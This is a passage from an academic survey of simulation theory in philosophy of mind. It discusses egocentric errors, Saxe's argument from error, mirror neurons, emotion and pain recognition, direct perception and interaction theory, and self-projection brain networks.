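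## When one's own mind gets in the way: errors as evidence

A three-year-old who expects Maxi to look in the cupboard credits him with knowledge that only she has. This is an egocentric error, in which someone wrongly attributes their own knowledge, desires or feelings to another person. Simulation theorists count such errors among their best evidence.

They reason that a simulator has only one mind to work with. If the chess player has left her knight undefended as a trap, she has to quarantine that knowledge, which means keeping it out of the simulation. If she fails, she will predict that her opponent will leave the knight alone. Quarantine should take effort, because real beliefs and desires have a stronger pull than imagined ones. So if people simulate, their mistakes should lean towards their own state of mind, especially when that state is strong or they are in a hurry.

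### The curse of knowledge

The "curse of knowledge" is the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when judging what a less informed person will think. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) tested for it in adults, using a harder version of the Maxi task. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four containers so that a red one is where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

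In a study by Birch and Bloom, Vicki leaves a violin in a blue container. While she is away, Denise moves it to another container and rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container when she returned. She should look in the blue one, where she left the violin. Participants who knew only that Denise had moved the violin to another container gave the blue container a 71% chance on average and the red one 23%. Those who knew it was in the red container gave the blue one 59% and the red one 34%. Those who knew it was in a purple container, which stood in a different spot, showed no clear bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts adults' judgements when it points to something the other person might plausibly do, such as going back to the old spot.

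The effect seems to be much smaller than this. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven times, with 3,074 people in all. Knowing that the violin was in the red container raised its rating by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. In their largest experiment, the ratings were 22% with this knowledge and 17% without it. In two of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the *purple* container also rated the red one higher than people who didn't know where it was, which egocentric error can't explain. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that people may have trouble simply because they have to keep two versions of events in mind.

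Results from a related task are also mixed. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) let people mark any point along a continuous space, so their answers could be slightly wrong. Three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults all expected someone with a false belief to search too close to where the object really was. Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018), in *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions*, could not reproduce the effect, though later experiments with more than 1,300 adults found it when people judged another person.

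O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, measured the influence of people's own knowledge more directly. Their 76 participants watched videos of a man moving some keys from one cup to another, either in front of a woman or while she was out of the room. They then answered a question by moving a computer mouse towards one of two boxes. If they had to resist naming the keys' real location when they reported the woman's false belief, the mouse should have veered towards the wrong box, but it veered no more than when they reported where the keys really were. People took longer to answer questions about her belief, whether it was true or false. This is good evidence that adults can report a simple false belief without having to resist their own knowledge. Simulation theorists can still say that people can easily quarantine what they know when there are only two cups to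 think about.

Children have more trouble. In *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom (2003) asked three- to five-year-olds what someone else would know. The younger children were more biased by their own knowledge, but they made mistakes only when they knew more than the other person. They did not assume that a better-informed person was as ignorant as they were. This is a problem for the idea that people attribute their own current states to others by default, since ignorance should then carry over as easily as knowledge. Failed quarantine explains the result better, because a child who doesn't know what is in a box has no belief about its contents that could get into her simulation.

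### Thirsty people and lost hikers

Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym about hikers who were lost without food or water. Some people answered before exercising and others just afterwards, when they were thirsty. The thirsty ones were more likely to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. They also expected the hikers to feel much as they themselves would in that situation.

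Van Boven and colleagues later described such judgements as having two steps. People first estimate how they would react to the situation, then adjust the estimate for differences between themselves and the other person. Either step can go wrong. The students who couldn't predict their own price for a mug would also have started from the wrong figure when predicting other students' prices, and adjusting perfectly for differences between them wouldn't have corrected that error.

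Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, suggest that people adjust too little because they stop at the first estimate that seems plausible. Suppose someone rates a curry's heat at 8 out of 10 and wonders how it will taste to a friend who grew up on hotter food. She starts at 8, considers 7, and settles on 6, although he would have said 4. If people work like this, they should be more egocentric when they have less time. In Epley and colleagues' experiments they were, and they were less egocentric when they had an incentive to be accurate. They were also slower to say that someone else would perceive something differently than to say he would perceive it in the same way. This slowness is weaker evidence because, as O'Connor and colleagues point out, people can also be slower to say where an object really is when someone else has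 a false belief about it, even though they have no egocentric bias to overcome in that case.

The hiker result depends on whom people are judging. *We don't project our visceral states* (Bownds, 2012) describes two experiments in which people who were outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks overestimated others' thirst. Both effects disappeared when participants believed that the other person held opposing political views, which suggests that people's own feelings don't affect every judgement they make about others. Perhaps people use themselves as a model only for those they see as similar, and rely on general beliefs or stereotypes for everyone else.

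### Whether a theory could produce the same errors

A theory theorist can explain many egocentric errors by adding a principle to the theory, such as "other people mostly believe what I believe". Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed thought 60% of students would agree, while those who refused thought only 27% would. Both groups could have reached their estimates by applying the principle to their own decision. This may have been reasonable, since a student who knows little about the others can treat her own choice as some evidence of theirs.

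Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, reply that simulation theorists need no extra principle, because a simulator starts from her own beliefs anyway. They add that the principle would be hard to apply. Someone who credited Maxi with all her own beliefs, and then added his false belief about the chocolate, would give him contradictory beliefs. This difficulty doesn't clearly favour either side, because a simulator also has to decide which of her own beliefs to remove, but simulation theory does have the simpler explanation.

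Simulation theory has a greater advantage in explaining the thirst result. A session at the gym doesn't change anyone's theory of how thirst works, but it does change people's judgements about the hikers. A theory theorist could say that being thirsty reminds people of what they know about thirst, and so makes them give that knowledge more weight. That is possible, but simulation theorists could have predicted the result from their claim that people use their own reactions to judge other people's.

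### Saxe's argument from error

Saxe accepts that simulation theory can explain the curse of knowledge, but she argues against the theory by pointing to other mistakes, which she compares to mistakes about a waterslide. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral slide, many people draw a path that keeps curving, as if the slide had given the tube a lasting tendency to turn. Someone who tested this with a miniature slide might misjudge the landing point, but her errors would fall evenly on both sides of it. Saxe thinks that errors consistently in one direction come from a false theory, and that people often make this kind of error about minds.

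One of Saxe's examples is an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes, a round one with red and green beads and a square one with only yellow beads. Both see that a bead from the round dish goes into a bag, but only the child knows it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly say red. Saxe argues that a child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who failed to quarantine their own knowledge would say green. She concludes that the children are applying the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

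Three-year-olds have odd ideas about the senses too. In a study by Jean Burr and Barbara Hofer, one puppet could see a cup of water but not touch it, and another could touch it but not see it. Three-year-olds answered at chance when asked which puppet could find out whether the water was warm. They had looked at and felt the cups themselves, so their own experience could have given them the answer. Saxe also points out that children understand that others' desires differ from their own at least a year before they understand this about beliefs. They have had both desires and beliefs all along, so having a mental state isn't enough to understand it in others.

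Adults usually expect people to be more rational than they are, as with the mugs, but are sometimes too cynical about them. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected an even stronger bias. A wife who used her own mind as a model of her husband's would have expected him to claim about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, as she had.

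Saxe's general point about the direction of errors is too strong. A miniature slide with too much friction would also produce errors in one direction, and egocentric errors are systematic even though she allows that simulation can produce them. Her examples are better evidence when the mistake matches what people believe about minds but doesn't match how their own minds work, which seems to be true of the married couples.

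### Replies to Saxe

Goldman and the psychologist Natalie Sebanz answered Saxe in 2005 with what they called "a different argument from error". They argued that people who use their own minds as models would be expected to make egocentric errors, so these errors count in favour of simulation.

Accounts that mix simulation with theory can explain Saxe's examples more directly. If theory helps to choose what goes into a simulation, a wife who thinks people are vain will give her imagined husband a wish to look good, and the simulation will produce a self-serving answer. Saxe accepts that a mixed account can explain all the errors, but says it gives up the simplicity that made simulation attractive. She is right that it needs a theory of mind as well. But Goldman and Heal had already accepted some role for theory, so her objection is weaker against them than against someone who thinks people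 understand others just by resonating with them.

Saxe quotes a more sweeping conclusion from Nichols and Stich (2003), who see a strong initial presumption that simulation underlies accurate rather than inaccurate mindreading. She rejects this because people using a theory made of useful shortcuts will usually get the right answer. The view also fits poorly with egocentric errors, which simulation seems to produce.

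Short and Riggs defend simulation without adding a theory. They argue that people often simulate in calm conditions and so lack a bias that affects the person they are simulating. In Milgram's obedience study, 26 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock. Fourteen Yale students who read a detailed description of the experiment expected between 0 and 3% to do so. An experimenter was giving the participants orders, and many showed extreme tension, while the students sat and reflected. Short and Riggs add that a person who reasons slowly and carefully may mispredict someone who decides quickly, even if neither is upset.

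Short and Riggs explain belief perseverance in the same way. Participants who were told they had done well or badly on a fake test had feelings about their scores, unlike the students who later predicted the participants' reactions. In the original research, people who watched a participant through a one-way mirror also kept their beliefs about that person's ability after learning that the scores were false. Short and Riggs take this to mean that observers share the bias once their situation is similar enough. But these observers were judging the participant's ability, not predicting what the participant would believe, so the result doesn't show that they could simulate the bias.

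The explanation fits Milgram's study best, though people who acted out the part in Bierbrauer's version still expected too little obedience. It fits the study of married couples worst. Short and Riggs suggest that spouses overestimated their own contributions because they remembered them more easily, and that their partners failed to simulate this. But people who leave out a bias should expect fair answers, and these spouses expected self-serving ones. When Kruger and Gilovich asked the students to explain their predictions, 83% said for at least one kind of event that people would be trying to look good, which sounds like a theory.

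Short and Riggs have a better explanation of the bead mistake. They suggest that the child represents the adult's ignorance by suppressing her own belief that the bead is green. She still knows that it came from the round dish, so it must be red or green. When she has to name a colour, green is still suppressed, so she says red. On this account, she makes the mistake because she has too little control over what she suppresses, not because she follows a false rule about ignorance. One could test this by measuring how well children hold back an obvious answer in tasks that don't involve other minds. If Short and Riggs are right, children who do this flexibly should make the mistake less often, even if they are no better at explaining what it means not to know something.

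### When another person's viewpoint intrudes

People's judgements can also seem to lean the other way, towards what someone else sees or believes, which psychologists call altercentric bias. Dana Samson and colleagues (2010) showed participants a room with a cartoon figure facing one wall and discs on some of the walls. When participants had to say how many discs they themselves could see, they were slower and made more mistakes if the figure could see a different number.

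Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress (2010) reported something similar for beliefs. Participants watched a ball roll behind a screen while a cartoon character also watched. The ball sometimes left while the character was away. When the screen dropped, participants pressed a key if the ball was there. They were faster to notice a ball they didn't expect if the character would have expected it, although nobody had asked them about the character.

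It is doubtful whether either result involves mindreading. Phillips and colleagues (2015) reproduced the ball effect but traced it to the timing of an attention check, a key press that participants had to make at different times in different conditions. The effect appeared when the researchers varied only this timing, but not when they varied only the character's beliefs. Samson's effect may also come from attention. Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues (2014) found the same interference when they replaced the figure with an arrow. Tiziano Furlanetto and colleagues (2016) gave the figure goggles and found interference only when participants believed it could see through them, but Jane Conway and colleagues (2017) repeated the test and found no sign that this belief mattered.

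The evidence of intrusion is clearer when people deliberately track someone's belief. O'Connor and colleagues repeated their experiment but told participants to remember where the woman thought the keys were. When her belief was false, participants were now slower to say where the keys really were, and the mouse veered towards the place she had in mind. The method could therefore detect one belief interfering with another, which makes it more significant that people's own knowledge had not interfered in the earlier experiment.

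In a 2016 chapter, Frédérique de Vignemont and Hugo Mercier asked whether altercentric bias is compatible with simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the chapter as a challenge to the argument from egocentric errors. If people start from their own point of view and move away from it slowly and with effort, another person's view shouldn't affect them before they have tried to work it out. Goldman's high-level simulation is typically voluntary, so it would not explain an automatic effect.

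But simulation theory can allow for intrusion once a simulation is running. Quarantine has to work in both directions, since the simulator must also keep imagined beliefs from affecting her own. Someone who simulates the woman's belief has the thought "the keys are in the red cup", which could easily interfere with her own belief that they are in the blue one. If she had only the theoretical thought "*she believes that* the keys are in the red cup", it would not conflict with her own belief. A theory theorist can reply that the two thoughts still mention different cups, which alone might make it hard for people to choose between "red" and "blue".

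### Which errors favour which account

An error is most informative when it changes with the state of the person making it. The finding about thirsty gym-goers is the best evidence for simulation, because exercise altered their thirst and their judgements about the hikers changed with it. The curse of knowledge also supports simulation, but less strongly, since the effect in adults is small and a theory theorist can also explain it by saying that people find it hard to ignore what they know.

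The results from married couples are the best evidence for theory, because people expected their spouses to show a bias that was absent from their own answers. The puppet results also favour theory, since the children would have done better by relying on their own experience than on whatever they used. The bead results are less decisive now that Short and Riggs have an alternative explanation. The tendency to expect too much rationality from others doesn't favour either side, because an over-simple theory and a simulation run in calm conditions would both produce it. So far, altercentric bias doesn't favour either side.

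The thirst and cold experiments also suggest that people change their method to suit the target. If so, an error may be evidence of how someone was thinking about one particular person, and asking the gym-goers about hikers with opposing politics might have led to a different conclusion about how they read minds.

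## Mirroring, and whether other minds can simply be perceived

The gym-goers who judged the lost hikers had to think about people who weren't there. We often understand people in front of us much faster. Someone who sees a stranger bite into a bad oyster and grimace knows at once that the stranger is disgusted, and doesn't seem to imagine anything first. Some simulation theorists attribute this to mirroring, which is automatic, low-level simulation. Some of their critics think people simply see the disgust, which would leave simulation with nothing to explain.

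### Mirror neurons

In the late 1980s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his team in Parma recorded single neurons in F5, an area of the macaque brain that helps plan movements. Many of these neurons fired when the monkey performed an action with a particular goal, such as grasping an object, whichever hand it used. A few years later the team noticed that some of them also fired between trials, when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter set out the next object. They named these cells mirror neurons.

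Mirror neurons responded when the monkey saw a hand or mouth act on an object, but not when it saw the object alone or a hand miming the action. For over 90% of these neurons, the action they responded to most strongly when the monkey watched clearly corresponded to the action they responded to most strongly when it acted.

The first human evidence was indirect. In 1995, Luciano Fadiga and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to people's motor cortex and measured the twitches in their hand muscles. The twitches were larger when people watched someone grasp an object than when they looked at objects or waited for a light to dim. The increase occurred only in the muscles they would have used to make the movement themselves.

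Brain scans later suggested that something similar happens with disgust, pain and touch. Goldman therefore uses the broader term "mirror mechanism" for a mechanism that becomes active both when a person undergoes a certain type of mental event and when she perceives a sign that someone else is undergoing one of the same type. The neuroscientist Ramachandran predicted that "mirror neurons will do for psychology what DNA did for biology". Jacob (2008) quotes this in *Mirror Neurons and Human Social Cognition* and asks which mental abilities mirror neurons are supposed to explain.

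### From a movement to a plan

In 1998 Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese proposed that mirror neurons carry out a basic form of simulation. When a monkey grasps a nut, its mirror neurons form part of a plan to grasp. When it watches someone else grasp one, the same neurons produce the same plan, but the monkey suppresses it and attributes it to the other individual. The monkey has worked back from a movement to the plan behind it. Nadia also works backwards when she explains Omar's walk, but she has to think of possible explanations, whereas seeing a grasping hand triggers the monkey's plan automatically.

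Gallese and Goldman found support in patients with prefrontal damage who compulsively imitate whatever an experimenter does. Perhaps everyone forms plans to imitate what they see, and these patients can't inhibit them. They also argued that theory theory gives no reason to expect an observer's muscles to prepare for the movement she is watching. For monkeys, they suggested only that mirror neurons are a primitive version of simulation, or an evolutionary precursor of it, and that they help an observer identify the plan behind a movement but not beliefs or more distant goals.

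If simulation requires resemblance and reuse, mirroring arguably counts as simulation. Stimulating mirror neurons makes a monkey perform a coherent action, so their primary function is plausibly to plan the monkey's own movements. The case for disgust is more speculative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that disgust evolved to protect people from things like spoiled food, and that evolution later co-opted the mechanism so that people could learn from each other's faces what not to eat.

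### Whether mirroring is imagination

Goldman thinks that pretence and imagination belong to high-level simulation, which people can at least sometimes control, but that mirroring is fully automatic. For example, people don't decide to imagine being disgusted when they see a disgusted face. So on his view mirroring can count as simulation without imagined inputs or a mechanism running off-line, as long as it meets his original definition, which is based on resemblance.

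Spaulding thinks this is too permissive, since it would include cases such as the baseball spectator. And if the two levels had different definitions, evidence for mirroring wouldn't support simulation theory in general. She prefers to keep one strict definition and widen the idea of imagination. Walton, Nanay and the philosopher Jennifer Church allow for imaginings or mental images outside a person's awareness or control. Even Goldman describes the states that enactment imagination produces as "conscious or covert, voluntary or automatic".

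Spaulding's proposal suits the mirroring of actions, because the observer's plan normally stays off-line. It suits disgust less well, because someone who feels queasy at the sight of a disgusted face may push her own plate away, which suggests that she feels faint but real disgust rather than an imagined substitute. The combined definition also excludes the baseball spectator anyway, so it leaves less need to call mirroring imagination.

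### Disgust, fear and anger

In 2003 Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned 14 men while they watched films of people sniffing a glass and looking disgusted, pleased or neutral. The men then inhaled disgusting and pleasant smells themselves. Part of the left anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, responded both to the disgusted faces and to the disgusting smells. *Both of Us Disgusted in My Insula*, an essay on mirror neurons and empathy, recounts that Goldman took this as evidence for "unmediated resonance", in which seeing an expression triggers weak activity in the brain areas for the emotion, with no pretend states in between.

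Scans can't show that people use this activity to recognise disgust, so Goldman's better evidence comes from people in whom an emotion is weakened. In 2000 Andrew Calder and colleagues described NK, a man with damage to the insula and nearby areas, who felt less disgust than most people and was bad at recognising it in others. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues studied SM, a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, who had trouble recognising fear in faces. Patients like her also show weaker bodily signs of fear. In 2002 Andrew Lawrence and colleagues found that a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in aggression, made people worse at recognising angry faces.

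Goldman and Chandra Sripada (2005) argued that simulation explains these paired deficits best. If people recognise an emotion by producing it in themselves, those who can't produce it should fail to recognise it. A theory theorist would have to suppose that the damage also destroyed stored information about that one emotion. Another possibility is that the two abilities rely on neighbouring brain areas, so one injury impairs both. Damage to one small area can take away both colour vision and the ability to recognise faces, though neither depends on the other. But it would be a surprising coincidence if this happened separately for disgust, fear and anger.

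The fear case has turned out to be weak. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*, points out that SM recognised fear normally once experimenters told her to look at people's eyes. Goldman also mentions this result. She had apparently been missing the most useful part of the face. People with amygdala damage can also recognise fear from posture and context, and can make a fearful face when asked. Yousefi Heris goes further and argues that people don't recognise fear, disgust or anger by simulation.

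Disgust is a better case for Goldman. People with Huntington's disease, which damages the disgust mechanism among much else, have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces. Yet they can still perceive faces well, know what disgust is, and recognise it from other visual cues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people recognise disgust in faces by mirroring it, but use a theory to recognise it from other cues, such as posture.

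Some simulation theorists think people recognise an expression by subtly copying it and then feeling the corresponding emotion. Kathleen Rives Bogart and David Matsumoto (2010) tested this online with 37 adults who had Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth. These participants recognised expressions as accurately as 37 matched controls, and those with the least facial movement did no worse than the rest of the Moebius group. This is strong evidence that people don't need to copy expressions to recognise them. The result doesn't count against unmediated resonance, because someone who can't wrinkle her nose can still feel disgusted.

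### Pain

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women, each with her partner sitting beside the scanner. A coloured signal showed which of them was about to receive an electric shock and whether it would hurt. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which are involved in the unpleasantness of pain, responded to the woman's own pain and to her partner's. Areas that register the location of pain on the body responded only to her own. She saw a signal rather than her partner's face, so she may have deliberately imagined his pain. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show mirroring.

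Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues (2015) went beyond correlation by changing how much pain people felt. Some of their 102 participants took an inert pill that they believed was a painkiller. They felt less pain from shocks and reported less empathy for someone else who was receiving them. Their insula and cingulate cortex also responded less. In a second experiment, with 50 people, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids largely removed the placebo's effects on pain and empathy. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues found that students who had taken a real painkiller, paracetamol, rated other people's pain as less severe.

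These studies resemble the thought experiment about the drug that makes someone reckless. A change in the observer's own pain system changed how she responded to another person's pain, which is hard to explain if she relied only on a theory. But the studies don't show that people need to feel pain to recognise it. A painkiller might also dull unpleasant feelings in general, including distress at seeing someone else hurt.

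The brain patterns for the two kinds of pain also differ in detail. Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016) scanned 28 people while they felt painful heat and while they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet. One pattern of activity distinguished high from low levels of people's own pain with 100% accuracy, and another did the same for observed pain. Neither pattern did better than chance when applied to the other kind of pain. So the overlap Singer found may reflect something both experiences involve, such as unpleasantness or a demand for attention, rather than pain itself.

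Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) compared 12 people born unable to feel pain with people who feel it normally. The two groups were about equally likely to see pain in facial expressions, and they gave similar ratings to written descriptions of painful situations. But when they watched films of accidents in which the victims showed no reaction, the people who couldn't feel pain gave lower and more variable pain ratings. In a later study, Danziger's group found that the insula and cingulate cortex of people with this condition respond normally to pictures of others in pain. This activity can hardly be re-creating the pain, since they have never felt any.

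This is roughly the reverse of Huntington's disease, in which people lose recognition from faces but keep it from other cues. The reason may be that people born without pain have had their whole lives to learn what it looks like in others, whereas Huntington's disease usually develops in adulthood. Either way, people don't need to mirror pain to recognize it in a face. Having felt pain seems to help most when no expression is visible, which suggests that people then imagine how the injury would feel.

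### Whether understanding comes first

The evidence about actions has attracted the most criticism. In one experiment that seems to favour simulation, a monkey watched a hand disappear behind a screen. Its mirror neurons fired if it had seen an object there beforehand, even though it couldn't see the hand grasp anything, but not if it had seen that nothing was there. In another experiment, a person picked up food and then either ate it or put it in a container. Some neurons responded differently to the two actions before any difference was visible.

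Many researchers concluded that mirror neurons represent what the person intends. Csibra argues in *Mirror neurons and action observation. Is simulation involved?* that if observers understand a goal by copying a movement, the copying should come first. But a neuron that responds to a hidden grasp seems to depend on an earlier process that identified the goal. Csibra thinks that other processes interpret the action, and that mirror neurons then reconstruct how someone would achieve the goal, which helps to predict the next movement. Jacob has a similar view, and on both accounts mirroring follows understanding rather than producing it.

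Jacob and Marc Jeannerod had earlier illustrated how little a movement shows about an intention. In their example, Dr Jekyll performs appendectomies on anaesthetised patients to cure them. Mr Hyde makes the same movements on patients who are awake, because he enjoys their pain. An observer who mirrored the movements would form the same plan in both cases. Spaulding makes a similar point about emotions. A blush can mean embarrassment, happiness, anger or a hot flush, so the observer needs other information to tell which. Mirroring therefore faces the same problem as generate-and-test, though Spaulding thinks mixed accounts can solve it, since mirror areas exchange information with areas that don't mirror.

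Saxe doubts that mirror neurons represent anything inside the other person's mind. The physical course of the action, including whether there was an object to grasp, can explain the results of both experiments with monkeys. She proposes a test in which an actor sees an apple on a table, and then something blocks her view. The monkey sees someone remove the apple, but the actor doesn't, so she still reaches for it. Her intention is the same as if the apple were there, but she is reaching towards an empty table. Saxe predicts that the monkey's mirror neurons would not fire.

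Saxe also argues, much as Gordon's critics do, that sharing a state isn't the same as attributing it to someone. Zaki and Ochsner (2011) likewise separate the two, and treat both as parts of empathy. Goldman agrees that mirroring isn't mindreading by itself, but disagrees with Saxe about whether judgements about someone's emotion ever depend on the mirrored state. The evidence from Huntington's disease suggests that judgements about disgust sometimes do.

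The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok (2009) complained that no one had tested whether monkeys stop understanding actions when their mirror neurons don't work. He also cited a study by Caroline Catmur and colleagues, who trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After the training, watching an index finger move prepared the muscles of their own little finger. Hickok argued that if people understood movements by mirroring them, the training should have made them mistake one finger for the other, but it evidently hadn't.

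Rizzolatti and Corrado Sinigaglia replied in 2010 that critics had misunderstood both the findings and the claim. They accept that people have several ways of understanding actions. They think mirroring is special because it alone lets an observer understand an action "from the inside", as something she could do herself. This version of the theory is harder to refute with cases in which people understand actions without mirroring, but it also claims less. If an observer can already tell that someone is grasping a cup to drink from it, it isn't clear what else she learns by understanding the action from the inside.

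Goldman instead replies that the evidence from emotions is stronger anyway. That seems right, particularly given a 2016 study in which Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, despite some variation, the participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand movements as efficiently as others did. Simulation theorists could point to a 2007 study by Valeria Gazzola and colleagues, in which two people born without hands or arms seemed to mirror hand actions with the brain areas they used to move their feet. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza's participants were also sensitive to which arm positions would be awkward, which they could hardly have learned from their feet.

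Mirroring does seem to contribute something to recognising actions. In 2014 John Michael and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to temporarily disrupt parts of people's premotor cortex. People were worse at recognising mimed hand actions after stimulation of the hand area than after stimulation of the lip area, and the reverse was true for mimed mouth actions.

More recent work has narrowed the claims. In a 2022 review, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that mirror areas help people to distinguish types of grip, for example, but not to infer intentions, and that attempts to explain autism by faulty mirror neurons had failed. In 2023 Jörn Pomper and colleagues reported that only about 20% of mirror neurons in F5 represented three ways of handling an object in the same way when a monkey watched as when it acted, and then only for part of the time. If this holds generally, even the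 resemblance between observer and actor is patchier than Gallese and Goldman supposed.

### Seeing an emotion in a face

The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi think that theory theorists and simulation theorists both start from the mistaken assumption that other minds are hidden, so that people need some way of getting from behaviour to the mind behind it. Influenced by phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it, they argue that we often perceive emotions and intentions directly. They draw on Max Scheler, who wrote a century ago that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with someone's joy in his laughter and his sorrow in his tears.

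Gallagher argues from experience that simulation is not our usual way of understanding people. If it were, we should often notice ourselves doing it, and we rarely do except when someone puzzles us. He also denies that mirroring is simulation. In his view, simulating requires a person to use a model and pretend something, and neurons do neither. Mirror neurons become active within about a tenth of a second of the visual signal, so he regards their activity as part of perceiving the action, not a later step.

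Zahavi adds that understanding an emotion is different from sharing it. Someone who sees a furious man coming towards her is likely to feel afraid, not furious, but she can easily see that he is angry. Simulation theorists can reply, citing the dopamine study, that she may also have a faint, unconscious anger. But Zahavi is right that her main feeling is a response to the man's anger rather than a copy of it.

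The obvious objection to Gallagher is that a process can seem direct and still depend on unconscious processing. Seeing a tomato feels direct, although the visual system computes its shape and distance from patterns of light. Someone who sees at once that a stranger is disgusted can't tell from her experience whether her brain mirrored his expression, applied a tacit theory or did something else. Goldman's account of mirroring is about these unconscious mechanisms, and his definition doesn't require anyone to pretend.

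Gallagher accepts that unconscious processes make such perception possible, but he sees no reason to describe them as simulating or theorising. To that extent both sides can be right, one about how people experience others and the other about what happens in their brains. His argument from experience is stronger against high-level simulation, which is supposed to be typically conscious. If people rarely notice themselves imagining another person's point of view, perhaps they rarely do it. Goldman can answer that people sometimes do it without noticing, but then he can't cite the familiar experience of putting ourselves in someone's place as evidence that we do it often.

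It is also unclear how anyone could literally see an emotion. Some defenders of direct perception say a smile is part of joy, so we see joy by seeing part of it, as we see a tomato by seeing its front. Jacob objects that if joy is only such behaviour, the view is a kind of behaviourism, and if joy is more than the smile, people still have to get from the smile to the rest. The tomato comparison partly answers this objection, since we can see a whole object without seeing its back. But people can smile without joy and feel joy without smiling, so a smile is much weaker evidence of joy than a tomato's front is of a tomato.

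Even if we can see joy, many beliefs have no visible expression. A chess player may see delight on her opponent's face, but she can't see that he has overlooked her trap.

### Interaction and stories

Gallagher calls his view interaction theory. He thinks philosophers and psychologists have concentrated too much on observers, such as children who watch Maxi's chocolate move, when people mostly understand each other by interacting. In the 1980s Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen let two-month-old babies interact with their mothers over live video. When they played the babies a recording of the same mother, whose smiles and speech no longer matched what the babies were doing, the babies became upset and looked away. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. If the finding is sound, babies are sensitive to whether someone is responding to them long before they pass any test of false belief.

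Gallagher, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo (2010) go further and suggest that interaction can be part of social understanding. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they may both step to the same side several times, though both want to get past. What happens depends on how their movements fit together, not just on what either person thinks. A simulation theorist can accept this and still ask how each person tells that the other wants to get past. Interaction gives people better evidence about each other and a chance to correct mistakes, but they still need a way to use that evidence.

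To explain how we understand puzzling actions, Gallagher relies on Daniel Hutto's proposal that children learn from stories how to explain what people do. In "Little Red Riding Hood", a girl talks to a wolf because she thinks he is her grandmother. As parents tell such stories and discuss them, children learn how beliefs and desires fit together as reasons, and what kinds of reasons people usually have. Hutto thinks children are learning a practice with norms about what makes sense, much as they learn to hold a conversation, and he denies that they acquire a theory.

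Critics object that a child couldn't follow the story without already knowing that people have beliefs. Hutto replies that children can have some grasp of beliefs and desires before they can combine them into explanations. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain where the earlier grasp comes from, and simulation is one possible source. Stories could also help with the step that simulation handles worst, since someone who has heard many stories about people can suggest many reasons for Omar's walk. A theory theorist might say that this stock of typical reasons is what he means by a theory.

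There is some evidence that talk about minds helps people understand them. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up while a new sign language was still forming. The oldest signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and did worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did better. These findings support Hutto's claim that adults can lack a skill that philosophers had taken for granted. They don't show that the signers learned the skill from stories, since the new signs could equally have helped them build a theory of how minds work, or keep an imagined belief separate from their own.

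## Brain networks and people who imagine differently

Pyers and Senghas studied mindreading in adults who had few words for it. Adults who have little imagination of some kind could be just as informative. If people read minds by imagining, those who find it hard to imagine should also find it hard to understand others, and the two abilities should use some of the same parts of the brain.

### One network for being somewhere else

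In *Self-projection and the brain*, Buckner and Carroll (2006) proposed that a single brain network lets people shift from their present point of view to another. For example, a woman sitting among the remains of a picnic may remember the meal, imagine clearing up, wonder how her friend would react to being asked to help, and work out where the nearest bin is. Buckner and Carroll call all four "self-projection" and suspect that each involves a simulation built from memories.

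Some of their evidence came from people with amnesia. A patient called D.B., who had lost his memory after his brain was starved of oxygen, could not say what he would be doing in the future. But he could still think about the future in general, and knew that pollution threatened to change the weather. The rest of the evidence came from brain scans. Remembering and planning activated much the same areas, and so did a task that Saxe had devised with Nancy Kanwisher, in which people read about someone with a false belief or about a camera with an out-of-date photograph. Only the stories about beliefs strongly activated these areas, although the photograph stories were equally complex. The areas also resembled the default network, which is active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do.

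This suited simulation theorists. In 2010 Goldman and Karen Shanton extended simulation theory to how people think about their own past and future. If remembering a party and working out what a friend is thinking both involve re-creating a state one isn't in now, it would make sense for the two to share a network.

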